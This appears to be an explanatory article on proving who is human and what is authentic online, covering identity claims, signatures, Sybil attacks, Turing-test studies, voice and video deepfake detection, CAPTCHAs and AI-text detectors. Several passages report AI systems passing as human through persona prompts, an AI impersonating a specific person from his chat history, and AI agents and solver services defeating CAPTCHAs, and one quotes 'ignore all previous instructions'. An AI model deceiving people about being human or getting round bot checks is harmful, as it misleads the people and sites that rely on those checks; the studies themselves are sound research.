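# Proving Who Is Human and What Is Authentic Online When AI Can Pass for a Person

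## What has to be proved about someone met online?

People who deal with each other over the internet have only text, sound and pictures to go on. For decades these were poor evidence of who was at the other end but fairly good evidence that it was a person, because only a person could hold a conversation or speak in a familiar voice. AI systems can now do both, and can generate video of a face to match the voice. Engineers, companies and governments have responded with a range of proofs, from identity checks to signed recordings. These establish different things, and much of the confusion about them comes from treating proof of one thing as proof of another.

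Cameron (2005), in *The Laws of Identity*, an essay on how people identify themselves online, used the word "claim" for an assertion that is open to doubt, and left the judging of it to whoever relies on it. Six claims are worth keeping apart:

1. There is a human here.
2. This is one human, and not one of many accounts that the same party runs.
3. This is a particular named person.
4. This is the same party as last time.
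5. This file came from this source.
6. This party may act for that person.

In the Turing test, a judge talks to a hidden party and guesses whether it is a machine, so the test addresses only whether the party is human. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites Meta's estimate that roughly 10% of the accounts active on its services each month are duplicates and about another 4% are fake. A duplicate account usually has a real person behind it, so even a perfect test for humans would not exclude it.

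Counting people does not require naming them either. Some websites ask a new user for a selfie with a driving licence when they only want to know whether a person is there. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) object in *Personhood credentials* that such a check collects the user's identity, which the site does not need. People can also recognise someone again without knowing their real name. Forum regulars may know a pseudonym for years and never learn whose it is. Authority is separate from all of these, since a secretary, a lawyer or an AI agent (a program that takes actions with little supervision) can be genuine and still have no permission to act for the person they mention.

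### Three cases

A mother answers the phone and hears her daughter's voice. The caller says there has been an accident and a lawyer needs money within the hour. The mother needs to know whether the caller is her daughter. Proof that the caller is human would not settle this, because a swindler using voice-cloning software is human too. Even a genuine voice would not be enough, because it could be a recording from a video the daughter once posted. If the lawyer then takes over the call, the mother also needs evidence that he acts for her daughter, which his name and licence to practise do not provide. And if the caller is her daughter, the mother still has only her daughter's word that the accident happened.

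The second case is a new account on an anonymous forum, say one for people with an illness they want to keep private. Its operator wants to know that a human opened the account and that this human does not already have several others. Adler and colleagues use such a forum as an example for the personhood credential, a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing who. Each issuer gives a person only one. A passport check would prove more than the forum needs and would probably drive away the people it exists for. In *Introduction*, Clark (2011), the internet's former chief protocol architect, writes that demands for real names can chill political speech and searches about sensitive health matters. But he also notes that when identity is weak, a user whom the moderators expel under one pseudonym can return under another. To enforce a ban, the forum therefore needs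 the check against multiple accounts, but not the user's name.

None of this makes the new member honest. A verified human can still invent symptoms, sell a quack cure or paste in paragraphs that a language model wrote. Porcelli proposes a part of the web open only to software that a person vouches for. This would limit how many visitors one person can appear to be, but Porcelli concedes that it would not show whether a machine wrote a page.

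Suppose a video shows a government minister accepting an envelope of cash. Viewers already know who the minister is and that the minister is human. They want to know where the file came from and whether anyone altered it on the way. Verifying that the uploader is human doesn't help, because a human can upload a fake. A news agency's digital signature would help by tying the file to the agency, but it wouldn't prove what happened in the room. A camera can make a faithful, signed recording of an actor, or of the real minister accepting an envelope with a birthday card in it. A missing signature also proves little, because a bystander's phone may not sign its recordings and the minister has no reason to vouch for the video.

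The video may also be authentic while the accounts sharing it are fake. Adler and colleagues describe a campaign in which many AI-run accounts only repost what real people wrote. Every post would pass a test of its origin. The campaign makes more people seem to care than do, and only a check that limits each person to one account would address it.

### Keys, signatures and credentials

Checking someone online is usually called authentication. The *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as a process in which someone proves possession and control of an authenticator, such as a password or a security key, that belongs to an account. A login therefore shows only that whoever holds the password has returned. Connecting the account to a name takes a separate process, identity proofing, in which an organisation collects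 and checks evidence about a person. Many services skip that step, and NIST accepts that the person behind a digital identity may be unknown and that one person may have several digital identities.

Most of the stronger authentication methods use a pair of keys, two related values that a computer generates together. The owner publishes one, the public key, and keeps the other, the secret key, private. To make a digital signature for a file, the owner's computer first runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly find two files that give the same number. The computer then combines that number with the secret key to produce the signature. Anyone who has the file, the signature and the public key can recompute the hash and check that the signature matches both the hash and the public key.

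A small example of RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, shows how anyone can check a signature that only the holder of a secret key can make. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the secret key is 7, and the file hashes to 4. The signer raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The checker cubes 16, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. A forger who alters the file gets a different hash and cannot work out its signature without the 7. The 7 is easy to find here because it can be worked out from the factors of 33, which are 3 and 11. Real RSA keys use products more than six hundred digits long, whose factors are much harder to find.

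A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed this file and that the file has not changed since. It does not hide the contents. As NIST notes, it also does not prevent replay, so a thief who copies a signed payment order can send it again. A challenge-response protocol prevents this by having the checker send a fresh random number for the other party to sign, which makes an old signature useless.

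A key pair can be useful even if nobody else has vouched for it. Clark imagines email users who each make their own credential. The recipient learns almost nothing from it on the first message, but by the tenth or the hundredth can be sure of dealing with the same party throughout, unless somebody has broken into that party's computer. Keys alone can thus support two of the six claims, that this is the same party as last time and that this file came from the holder of this key. They can't show whether the holder is human, since a program can keep a secret key as well as a person can.

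The other claims need somebody to vouch for them. *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.1* (Alkhraishi, Andrieu and colleagues, 2026), a draft guide from the web standards body W3C, describes the three roles involved. An issuer, such as a university, signs a statement that Pat is a graduate. Pat, the holder, keeps this signed statement, called a credential, perhaps in a wallet on a phone. An employer, the verifier, checks the signature with the university's public key.

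The employer must still find out whether the person presenting the credential is Pat. A police officer can do this with a driving licence by comparing the photograph with the driver's face. Online, the university can include Pat's public key in the credential, and the employer can then send a challenge for Pat to sign with the matching secret key. A valid signature shows that the person responding has access to Pat's secret key. That person is usually Pat, but someone using Pat's lent or stolen phone would also pass. The employer must also decide whether to trust the issuer. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) has to leave that decision to each verifier's own rules, because a diploma mill's signature is mathematically as valid as a real university's.

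### One party, many accounts

Of the six claims, the one about multiple accounts is the hardest for software to settle alone. In what computer scientists call a Sybil attack, one party uses many identities to pose as many independent participants. The name comes from a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. The 2002 paper that made the term standard was about peer-to-peer networks, in which ordinary computers store files for one another. Such a network keeps copies of a file on several machines so that one hostile machine cannot destroy it, but this fails if those machines are all the same machine under different names. Fake reviews and ballot stuffing work the same way.

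In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur asked what a computer can learn about strangers it knows only through their messages. The computer can get information from a trusted authority, its own tests, or the word of other participants. Douceur examined how much it can learn without the trusted authority.

A test can show that two identities are distinct only if it demands something that one party could not do alone. The tester might send each identity a different puzzle that takes a lot of computing to solve, and set a short deadline. But the puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to solve in time, so an attacker with a hundred times that participant's computing power can pass as a hundred identities. The tests must also all run at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another, each under a new name, without limit.

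Relying on others to vouch for a newcomer works no better. Suppose that everybody accepts a newcomer if q accepted members vouch for them. Once attackers control q identities, they can vouch for as many invented ones as they like. Even a single attacker with the weakest machine can gain extra identities if honest members do not test newcomers at the same time. With 1,000 honest members and q set at 50, the attacker can divide the members into 20 groups of 50 and approach each group at a different hour under a different name. Each name collects the 50 endorsements it needs, so the network admits one attacker as 20 participants. In general, the number of identities an attacker can gain this way is the number of honest members divided by q, rounded down.

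Douceur concluded that without a logically central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under conditions that no large system can meet: participants must have nearly equal resources, they must all be tested at the same time, and each new identity must be vouched for by more participants than there are attackers. The authority can be something other than a government office, and a system's designers may not notice that they depend on one. For example, a system that tells its members apart by network address relies on the organisations that hand out addresses.

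Douceur's proof is about computers, so applying it to people takes some care. Computing power varies enormously between participants, but everyone has the same 24 hours in a day, so a test that consumed human attention might come closer to the equality that Douceur thought unrealistic. Idena, a proof-of-personhood network, had its members take tests simultaneously. According to Porcelli, the keys ended up rented out to "puppeteers", which suggests that equal resources do not stay equal once people can hire one another. Having an authority issue certificates is not enough to solve the problem either. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each person gets only one certificate, and that in practice somebody has to check by hand or in person.

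### Why the internet has no such check

The internet's designers set out to connect machines. *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (Clark, 1988) lists seven of their goals in order of importance. The first was to keep the network working when parts of it failed, which suited a military project, and the last was accountability for the use of resources. In a 2013 commentary, Clark remarked that the list does not contain the word "security", which he found odd in retrospect.

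Each packet of data carries the addresses of its source and destination, and the source address points to a machine. Clark and Landau, in *Untangling Attribution*, separate three things that people may want to know when they ask who did something online: the machine's owner, its location, and the individual responsible. The source address is a reasonable starting point for identifying the machine, but a poor one for identifying the individual. Senders can sometimes forge it, although they then receive no replies. In one experiment that Clark and Landau cite, nearly a third of internet customers could forge it undetected.

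The omission was partly deliberate. Clark recalls that the designers of email wanted anyone to be able to write to anyone, and disliked the idea of "Internet driver's licenses". His larger argument is that a check built into the network would work the same way for every use, whether by a bank's customer or by a dissident in a repressive country. So the designers left identity to the services that run on top of the network. Banks built strong checks, while medical information sites avoided asking users who they were. Clark's argument seems sound against a single compulsory check, but it doesn't apply to optional ones. The arrangement also had a drawback. Cameron described it in 2005 as a patchwork of workarounds, under which hundreds of millions of people had learned to type their names and passwords into almost any form that appeared on a screen.

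The patchwork was tolerable partly because deception took work. Douceur's paper opens with a line from the media scholar Judith Donath, who reported the view that a person can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". Somebody had to write each false persona's posts, remember its history and answer when people replied. After a ban, they had to set up new accounts and disguise the connection again. Adler and colleagues argue that this dependence on human labour limited both the scale and the quality of attacks. They expected cheap and capable AI to remove the limit, since one operator could then run many patient, long-lasting deceptions at once. Programs already produced more than 53% of web traffic in 2025, according to a figure that Porcelli quotes. That total includes search engines' crawlers and other programs with no intent to deceive, so it measures how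 much of the web's activity has no person directly behind it, not how much is fraud.

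## Can people still tell a person from a machine?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, implies that fluent writing is evidence of a person only if people are more likely than machines to write fluently. Suppose a reader thinks a stranger is equally likely to be a person or a machine, and that 90% of people but only 1% of machines write fluently. Among 100 people and 100 machines, 90 people and one machine will write fluently, so the chance that a fluent stranger is a machine is 1 in 91, or about 1%. If 90% of machines write fluently too, there will be 90 fluent people and 90 fluent machines, and the chance is 50%, the same as before the reader saw the writing.

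The reader is equally skilled in both cases, and only the ratio between the two rates has changed, from 90:1 to 1:1. The same happens with any other cue, such as a typo or an intake of breath, once machines produce it as often as people do. The reader then has only the starting odds to judge by. With those alone, a reader can still be fairly confident that a colleague at a known address is human, but not that a stranger on a dating site full of bots is.

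### Chatting with strangers

In Turing's original test, which is harder for machines than a one-to-one chat, the judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time and has to pick the person. Jones and Bergen gave modern chatbots this test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) and added a longer replication in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). Nearly 500 people took part in all. In the first two experiments, 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants took turns as judge and human witness. The judge had five minutes and saw both conversations on a split screen. The software delayed the machines' messages according to their length, so that speed would not give them away. A typical game had eight messages and lasted a little over four minutes.

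The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human. Guessing would give 50%.

| System | Persona prompt, 5 minutes | Minimal prompt, 5 minutes | Persona prompt, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% | not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% | not tested |
| ELIZA (takes no prompt) | 23% | 23% | 17% |

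ELIZA is a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple hand-written rules. The study included it to check that the judges could spot a weak machine, and they usually did.

Giving GPT-4.5 a persona in its prompt doubled its score. Without the persona, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA. In both versions of the prompt, the model was told that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge, and was given the rules and some recent news. In the persona version, it was also told to play a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models could behave like people but were not good at working out what that required. This weakness offers little protection, since anyone who wants to deceive people can write a paragraph of instructions. GPT-4o's 21% is not a fair measure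 of its ability, because nobody gave it the persona.

A machine can beat real people at seeming human. Jones and Bergen point out that judges compare each witness with their own ideas of a person and an AI, and either idea can be wrong. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because they did not think an AI would be so rude. The real people had no instructions to play an introverted 19-year-old, and might have scored better if they had.

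Most judges also asked unhelpful questions. In 61% of games they made small talk about the witness's day or job, which models can imitate easily. Asking about human experiences was among the least effective approaches, probably because the models' training data is full of descriptions of such experiences. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a command such as "ignore all previous instructions", but few did this, and those who did may have been better judges to begin with. Knowing a lot about language models, or using chatbots often, did not help.

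One can reasonably object that five minutes is short, that the judges had no training, and that they had nothing to lose by being wrong. In the replication, another 205 people played 396 fifteen-minute games, with almost three times as many messages per game. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Judges still could not pick out the human more often than chance. This only partly answers the objection about time, because many real deceptions take much longer than fifteen minutes, and an experiment on romance scams ran for a week. The objection about training still stands, because Jones and Bergen did not recruit experts or let judges practise with feedback. Students, who could quiz each other about campus life, were somewhat harder to fool than the online participants, but GPT-4.5 still beat their real classmates 69% of the time.

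Developers have released stronger models since GPT-5, but a stronger model is not necessarily better at passing as human. GPT-5 was judged human 59% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4.5 with the same persona, although the longer games and different judges make the two results hard to compare. The safest conclusion is that a chatbot with suitable instructions can pass as human to ordinary people in a short written conversation, and that newer models are at least capable of the same.

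Most members of a forum never question a newcomer and only read what the newcomer writes to others. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) tested judges in a similar position by giving transcripts of earlier Turing tests to 109 students who had not taken part in them. They were right 48.6% of the time, against 64.8% for the people who had asked the questions. The students judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human in 78% of cases and the real humans in only 58%. The two groups of judges came from different populations, so reading instead of asking may not explain the whole drop.

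### Imitating a particular person

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Personal Imitation Game, which tests whether a machine can also pass for a particular person. A judge chats with two players who both claim to be someone the judge knows. One is that person, called the target, and the other is an impersonator. The three discuss a set topic, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, for up to ten minutes.

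Wellyanto and colleagues first ran the game with ten groups of three people who knew each other well. From ten minutes of typing about an elephant, judges identified the real target in 17 of 30 rounds, hardly better than a coin toss. So even without AI, people do not easily recognise someone they know from such a short exchange.

The team then built an AI impersonator of the lead author. It drew on 434,085 messages from about ten years of his chats, along with a personality test, notes on his writing style and a short autobiography. For each reply, the software found the 50 most relevant stretches of old conversation and passed them to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, with instructions to write as he would. This required no extra training and cost about four cents per request. The judges were 20 of his friends, who had known him for two to thirteen years.

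In ten rounds, the AI and a human friend of the author both pretended to be him, and judges chose the AI in seven. In twenty other rounds, the AI competed with the author himself, and judges chose the author in thirteen. Neither result differs reliably from chance. Judges guessing at random would choose the AI in at least seven of ten rounds about one time in six, so the claim that the AI imitates the author better than his friends do is still a guess. When researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected it.

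The judges' comments are more informative than the scores. The AI imitated the author's style but overdid it, using too many emojis and repeating the same greeting. It didn't push back when insulted, and it ignored a mention of a trip the author and his friend had taken together. A newer model might well do better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had already retired by the time the paper came out.

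The rules also protected the impersonators by barring personal questions that would make the game trivial, such as what the judge had given the target for a birthday. A suspicious friend outside the game would ask exactly that kind of question. The result is therefore good evidence that style is weak proof of identity, but much weaker evidence about whether an impostor could fool a friend who was determined to check.

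### Voices

People on the phone can judge a voice as well as words. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports the largest test of how well they judge voices, a public online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments. In each round, players heard one clip, which was equally likely to be real or fake, and said which they thought it was. The fakes came from 138 speech systems. Müller ran the same game in 2021 with 472 players and 13 systems, so the results can be compared.

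Accuracy on fakes barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on genuine speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%, so players now called more than a third of the real recordings fake. Müller and Choong conclude that listeners have become more sceptical but no worse at hearing the traces that synthesis leaves. Their figures suggest that the fakes also improved, because players who had only become readier to answer "fake" would have caught more fakes, and these players caught slightly fewer.

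Players' success also varied widely depending on which system made the fake. They caught about three-quarters of the fakes from one older family of systems but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, which anyone can buy. Detection software scored 94.5% on the same clips, though such software often does worse on fakes from systems it wasn't trained on.

The size of the shift is uncertain. Players chose to take part, and the game was designed to show them the harder fakes more often. Two of the three collections that supplied the genuine clips appeared only after the 2021 study, so some of the fall may be due to different recordings rather than different listeners. Growing suspicion could plausibly explain part of a drop as large as 8.6 points, but two snapshots can't establish how much.

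Practice helped a little. Players saw the correct answer after each round, and their accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after more than fifteen, then stopped improving.

Scam calls may be harder to judge. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, wrote openings for four typical frauds, such as a call from a bank or a prize notification, and had both people and a commercial speech system read them. The 22 listeners were right only 37.5% of the time. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. Many relied on pauses and filler words, which the researchers had written into the scripts for both kinds of voice. The exact score is weak evidence because the study used only two human speakers and two synthetic voices, so one person who read stiffly could have pulled it below chance. The finding that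 filler words are an unreliable sign of a human speaker is more likely to hold up, for the same reason that fluency is unreliable.

*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes an experiment by Barrington and colleagues in which people heard a real speaker and a clone. About 80% of the time, they thought both were the same person. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right about 60% of the time. Knowing the speaker does not guarantee that listeners will recognize a clone. In one of a dozen earlier studies reviewed in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026), people who knew a professor's voice correctly identified a clone of it in only 37% of cases.

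Gohsen and colleagues also tested whether distraction makes people worse at detecting clones. Thirty people judged cloned newsreaders while doing a simple memory task, which generally did not impair their judgment. But a memory task is much less distressing than hearing that one's daughter has been in an accident, so the mother should take little reassurance from this result.

AI seems to imitate people less convincingly in live spoken conversation than in other forms. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a Turing test for systems that listen and answer in speech, human judges classified about 73% of the dialogues correctly. A machine that can speak a prepared line convincingly may still be less convincing when it has to take turns.

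### Video

In most studies of recent video generators, people correctly judged whether a clip was real about 60% of the time. The study with the most ordinary viewers, *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), showed 973 American adults silent clips of everyday scenes in November 2025. Half the clips were real and half were made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Viewers were right 62.5% of the time. If a clip is equally likely to be real or AI-generated, and viewers misjudge both kinds equally often, a viewer's judgment that it is AI-generated raises the probability of that from 50% to only 62.5%.

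On average, the viewers predicted their own scores almost exactly, but they ranked themselves well above the middle of the population. Viewers who were overconfident about individual clips tended to call more of them human-made and were more willing to share them with friends. The study can't show whether overconfidence makes people more willing to share.

The way a clip is made matters as much as the viewer. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, asked 87 people to judge 36 clips, also silent. Viewers caught 79% of the clips that software had animated from a still image but only 43% of those it had generated from a written description. They were right about 64% of the real footage but did no better than chance on real scenes of nature. Viewers answered "AI" for fewer than half of all clips, so the averages don't support the general bias towards suspecting AI that Sarfraz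 and colleagues see in these results. The suspicion seems to be limited to certain subjects, such as scenery.

Results are similar for footage of disasters and other crises. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), reviewers judged nearly 18,000 videos, with three reviewers per video. They were right in 60.3% of judgments on generated clips and 71.9% on real ones. They could also answer "uncertain", which counted as wrong, so these figures are not directly comparable with those from studies that forced a choice.

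Chen and Goh (2026) report better results in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, where 195 young adults correctly judged 79% of real videos and 72% of deepfakes. The clips had sound and showed public figures, so viewers could draw on what they knew of the person. Many of the fakes also used face swaps or altered lip movements, which may be easier to spot than a fully generated scene. Viewers were as confident about the deepfakes as about the real videos, although they were wrong about the deepfakes more often, so they could not have relied on their confidence to decide which videos to check.

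### Doubt about genuine recordings

Rejecting a genuine recording or call can do as much damage as believing a fake, for instance when a parent hangs up on a child who really is in trouble. Müller and Choong regard this as a risk to journalism, courts and private life that can arise without any actual deepfake. They want public awareness campaigns to warn against excessive suspicion as well as fakes.

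When fakes are rare, most of the recordings that people call fake may be genuine. Suppose that one recording in a hundred is fake and that people judge recordings as the players did in 2026. Out of 10,000 recordings, they would call 71 of the 100 fakes fake, but also about 3,550 of the 9,900 genuine recordings, so 98% of their accusations would be wrong. People would presumably make fewer accusations if they expected fewer fakes than in a game where half the clips are fake. But for even half of their accusations to be right, they would have to cut false accusations to about a fiftieth while still catching as many fakes.

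Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught by a real recording can claim it is fake. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend". *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), an article on evidence before the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who responds to a video of himself issuing an unlawful order by claiming that the audio is cloned. The claim can complicate the proceedings even if the judges don't believe it.

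*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as a Bayes calculation, in which a recording's deniability is the chance that it is fake given everything the audience knows. Based on the 2026 listening results, if 1% of recordings in circulation are fake, a recording that a listener has judged to be real has about a 0.5% chance of being fake. That chance rises to 10% if 20% of recordings are fake, and to 31% if half are. As fakes become more common, a minister filmed taking an envelope of cash can therefore deny the same video more plausibly. This deniability depends on how common the audience believes fakes to be, so exaggerated warnings about deepfakes would also help the minister.

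In practice, audiences may give little weight to how a recording looks or sounds. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines reactions in Sudan to an AI-generated recording in which General al-Burhan appeared to order an attack on civilians. Only 10.3% of the comments mentioned AI use. People mostly judged the recording by who had posted it and whether it suited their politics, and many rejected it for those reasons without detecting anything wrong with the audio. They were right, but the same habit would lead them to reject a genuine recording posted by an opponent.

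## Can puzzles and detection software tell instead?

Websites were using software to tell people from programs long before chatbots could pass as people. A site that opens thousands of accounts a day cannot have someone question each applicant, so it sets a puzzle that is easy for people but hard for programs, and software checks the answer. Such a puzzle is called a CAPTCHA, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart".

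A CAPTCHA resembles the tests that Douceur analysed, but the scarce resource is human perception instead of computing power. If programs can't pass, a human must have solved the puzzle. Since one person can solve only so many puzzles in an hour, CAPTCHAs also limit how many accounts one party can open. They work only while some task is easy for people but not for programs, and only if attackers can't cheaply hire people to do it.

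### From distorted letters to background scores

The first CAPTCHAs asked users to type out distorted letters. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (Chen, Zhai et al., 2026) describes how designers moved on to photographs once programs could read the letters, and then to puzzles that take several steps of reasoning. In Google's reCAPTCHA v2, for example, the user sees a grid of pictures and has to click every square with a traffic light.

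Its successor, reCAPTCHA v3, normally shows no puzzle. It collects signals about the visitor's behaviour, browser, cookies and browsing history, and turns them into a score between 0 (probably a bot) and 1 (probably a human). Each site chooses its cut-off, and the default is 0.5. Turnstile, a rival from the internet company Cloudflare, checks the browser in the background. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) searched the landing pages of 350,174 popular sites for four major services and found at least one on 35,786. Of the services found, reCAPTCHA v3 made up 67% and the older v2 25%. The true number of sites is higher, because many put their checks on login pages instead.

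Sites like checks that run in the background because puzzles drive customers away. But a high score shows only that a browser resembles the ones ordinary customers use, which is indirect evidence that a person is sitting at it. A real person with a new laptop and no browsing history also looks unfamiliar, and may get a puzzle as a fallback.

### How often programs pass

In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) tested free software on an ordinary laptop in 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions. The software passed 92.6% of them, and half of the successful sessions took less than a minute. The browsers had no history and no Google account, which should have made Google's system most likely to flag them as bots.

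The software was much less accurate on single puzzles. In offline tests it got 58% of one kind of grid exactly right and 43.5% of the other. It did better in live sessions because a visitor who fails usually gets another puzzle, and because Google seems to accept slightly wrong answers, since people also disagree about whether a square containing the edge of a bus counts.

Retries make it much easier for a program to pass. If a program solves 43.5% of puzzles and its attempts are independent, its chance of failing five in a row is 0.565 to the fifth power, or about 6%, so it has about a 94% chance of solving at least one. A site can't easily prevent this by allowing only one attempt, because people make mistakes too. If people solve 90% of puzzles, a one-attempt limit turns away one customer in ten. Allowing five attempts turns away almost no customers but lets in about 94% of the programs.

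Real attempts are not fully independent. In the offline tests, the software solved none of the 24 grid puzzles of the harder kind that involved finding pedestrian crossings, so retrying those would not have helped. Google's system can also keep setting puzzles while it still rates a user as suspicious, and most of the failed sessions ended at the researchers' limit of twenty puzzles. The measured 92.6% already includes both effects, so it is a better guide than the calculated 94%.

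Attackers who don't want to run their own solving software can buy the answers. Commercial solver services use hired people, software or both, and charge $0.10 to $5 per thousand puzzles. Ousat and colleagues tested seven of them, running 100 trials of each check a service supported. All seven passed reCAPTCHA v2 every time, and the six that offered Turnstile always passed that too. Only two offered hCaptcha, another puzzle service. Both always passed its easy version, but one passed the hard version every time and the other 58% of the time. Success rates against reCAPTCHA v3 ranged from 0% to 63% and averaged 23%.

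Some services answered within ten seconds, which suggests software, while others took most of a minute or longer, as a hired person might. A hired person's answer shows that a human took part, but not that the human is the one who wants the account. At these prices, a puzzle costs an attacker at most half a cent. That may deter a spammer who earns less than that per account, but not a fraudster who hopes to steal thousands of dollars.

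The 23% for reCAPTCHA v3 looks more encouraging for websites. Ousat and colleagues doubt that the advantage will last, because a background check has to rely on signals that ordinary people can produce, which attackers can also acquire. They also gave six off-the-shelf AI agents twenty attempts at each check and found that reasoning ability did not decide the outcome. One agent failed every time, another declined to try because of its safety policy, and only one passed reCAPTCHA v3 consistently.

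### Where agents still fail

General-purpose agents still fail many puzzles, perhaps mostly because they haven't been trained on them. Chen and colleagues tested agents on 1,000 puzzles of seven kinds. GPT-5.4 solved 56.8% and Gemini 3 Flash 59.9%. An open model solved 39.3% before training on these kinds of puzzle and 84.2% afterwards. The training carried over unevenly to 26 types of real-world CAPTCHA that were not in the training data. On these, the trained model beat the original by only 11 percentage points on average, and its scores ranged from 0% to 100%.

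In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) studied which conditions make agents fail. They gave eight models ten types of puzzle, first on a clean page and then on a page full of distracting content. They also made some types harder. In the last version, a correct answer counted only if the clicks and drags leading to it were consistent with actually solving the puzzle. The table shows the average success rates of the three strongest models.

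| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean page | 90% | 74% | 70% |
| Distracting page | 79% | 66% | 70% |
| Harder puzzles (five types) | 62% | 24% | 37% |
| Solving process also checked (eight types) | 24% | 45% | 26% |

All three models transcribed the distorted text perfectly, so the original CAPTCHA can no longer tell them from people. Checking the solving process was much more effective, but a model that passes 45% of the time still has a 95% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. These models date from early 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones.

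Using new kinds of pictures would not help for long. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) reports a solver with 85.4% accuracy that typically learns an unfamiliar category of image after one or two encounters. Puzzles can still slow down a careless or badly funded attacker, but passing one is now weak evidence that a human is present.

### Automated does not mean deceptive

In June 2026 Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said bots made up about 56% of all internet traffic, with a peak of 62% in one week (TechSpot, 2026). He had not expected bots to overtake people until near the end of 2027. The exact figure deserves some caution because Cloudflare sells protection against bots and sees its own customers' traffic best, but it is close to the 53% that Porcelli quotes for 2025.

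Much of this traffic is harmless or useful. It includes search engines' crawlers and programs that companies use to check that their sites are working. An AI agent may compare prices for a customer who intends to buy something, and a shop that blocks it loses the sale. Li and colleagues, whom Ousat and colleagues cite, observed bots for seven months and classed 57% of them as plainly malicious. Multiplying that share of bots by the 56% share of traffic would not give the malicious share of traffic, because one busy search crawler can produce more traffic than many small bots.

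For a shop, whether a visitor is human may matter less than whether it has the authority to act for a real customer. Cloudflare and several browser makers are developing anonymous tokens to replace CAPTCHAs, meant for both people and the agents that work for them.

### Detectors of AI text

Other software examines the content instead of the visitor. It looks for traces that a generator leaves by accident, unlike a watermark, which a developer adds on purpose. Older text detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model, because models tend to choose more predictable words than people do. Newer ones learn the differences from large collections of human and AI writing.

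Newer detectors are far better. *MELD* (2026) compares detectors when each is set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts. On a test that included AI texts altered to avoid detection, three commercial tools caught 93% to 98% of the AI texts. GLTR, an older tool based on word predictability, caught 36%.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that general-purpose models can now detect AI-written text without special training. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, each caught about 97% of fully AI-written texts. Among 9,687 English texts written by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram, but that would not explain why Google's model did about as well.

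The models could also explain their decisions. They associated hedged statements and explicitly stated morals with AI, and precise technical detail with people. But some explanations were misleading. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before the era of chatbots. When it argued this about texts that AI had written or edited from a person's ideas, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35%.

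These results apply to documents that averaged 751 words, far longer than most chat messages or forum posts. Accuracy is also lower on mixed writing. The best model in a smaller sample, Claude Fable 5.2, correctly attributed the wording to AI in 81% of cases where a person had supplied the ideas. Some of those edits had changed only about 2% of the words, so it is debatable whether "AI" was the right answer. Even a detector that is right about the wording may not help the operator of the illness forum, because a genuine patient may use a chatbot to tidy up a post and a swindler can write one by hand.

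### Unfamiliar voices and videos

Voice detectors look for irregularities in the sound, such as abrupt breaks in the wave pattern. Researchers often report a detector's equal error rate, which is its error rate at the setting where the share of fakes it misses equals the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. A perfect detector would score 0%, and random guessing would score 50%.

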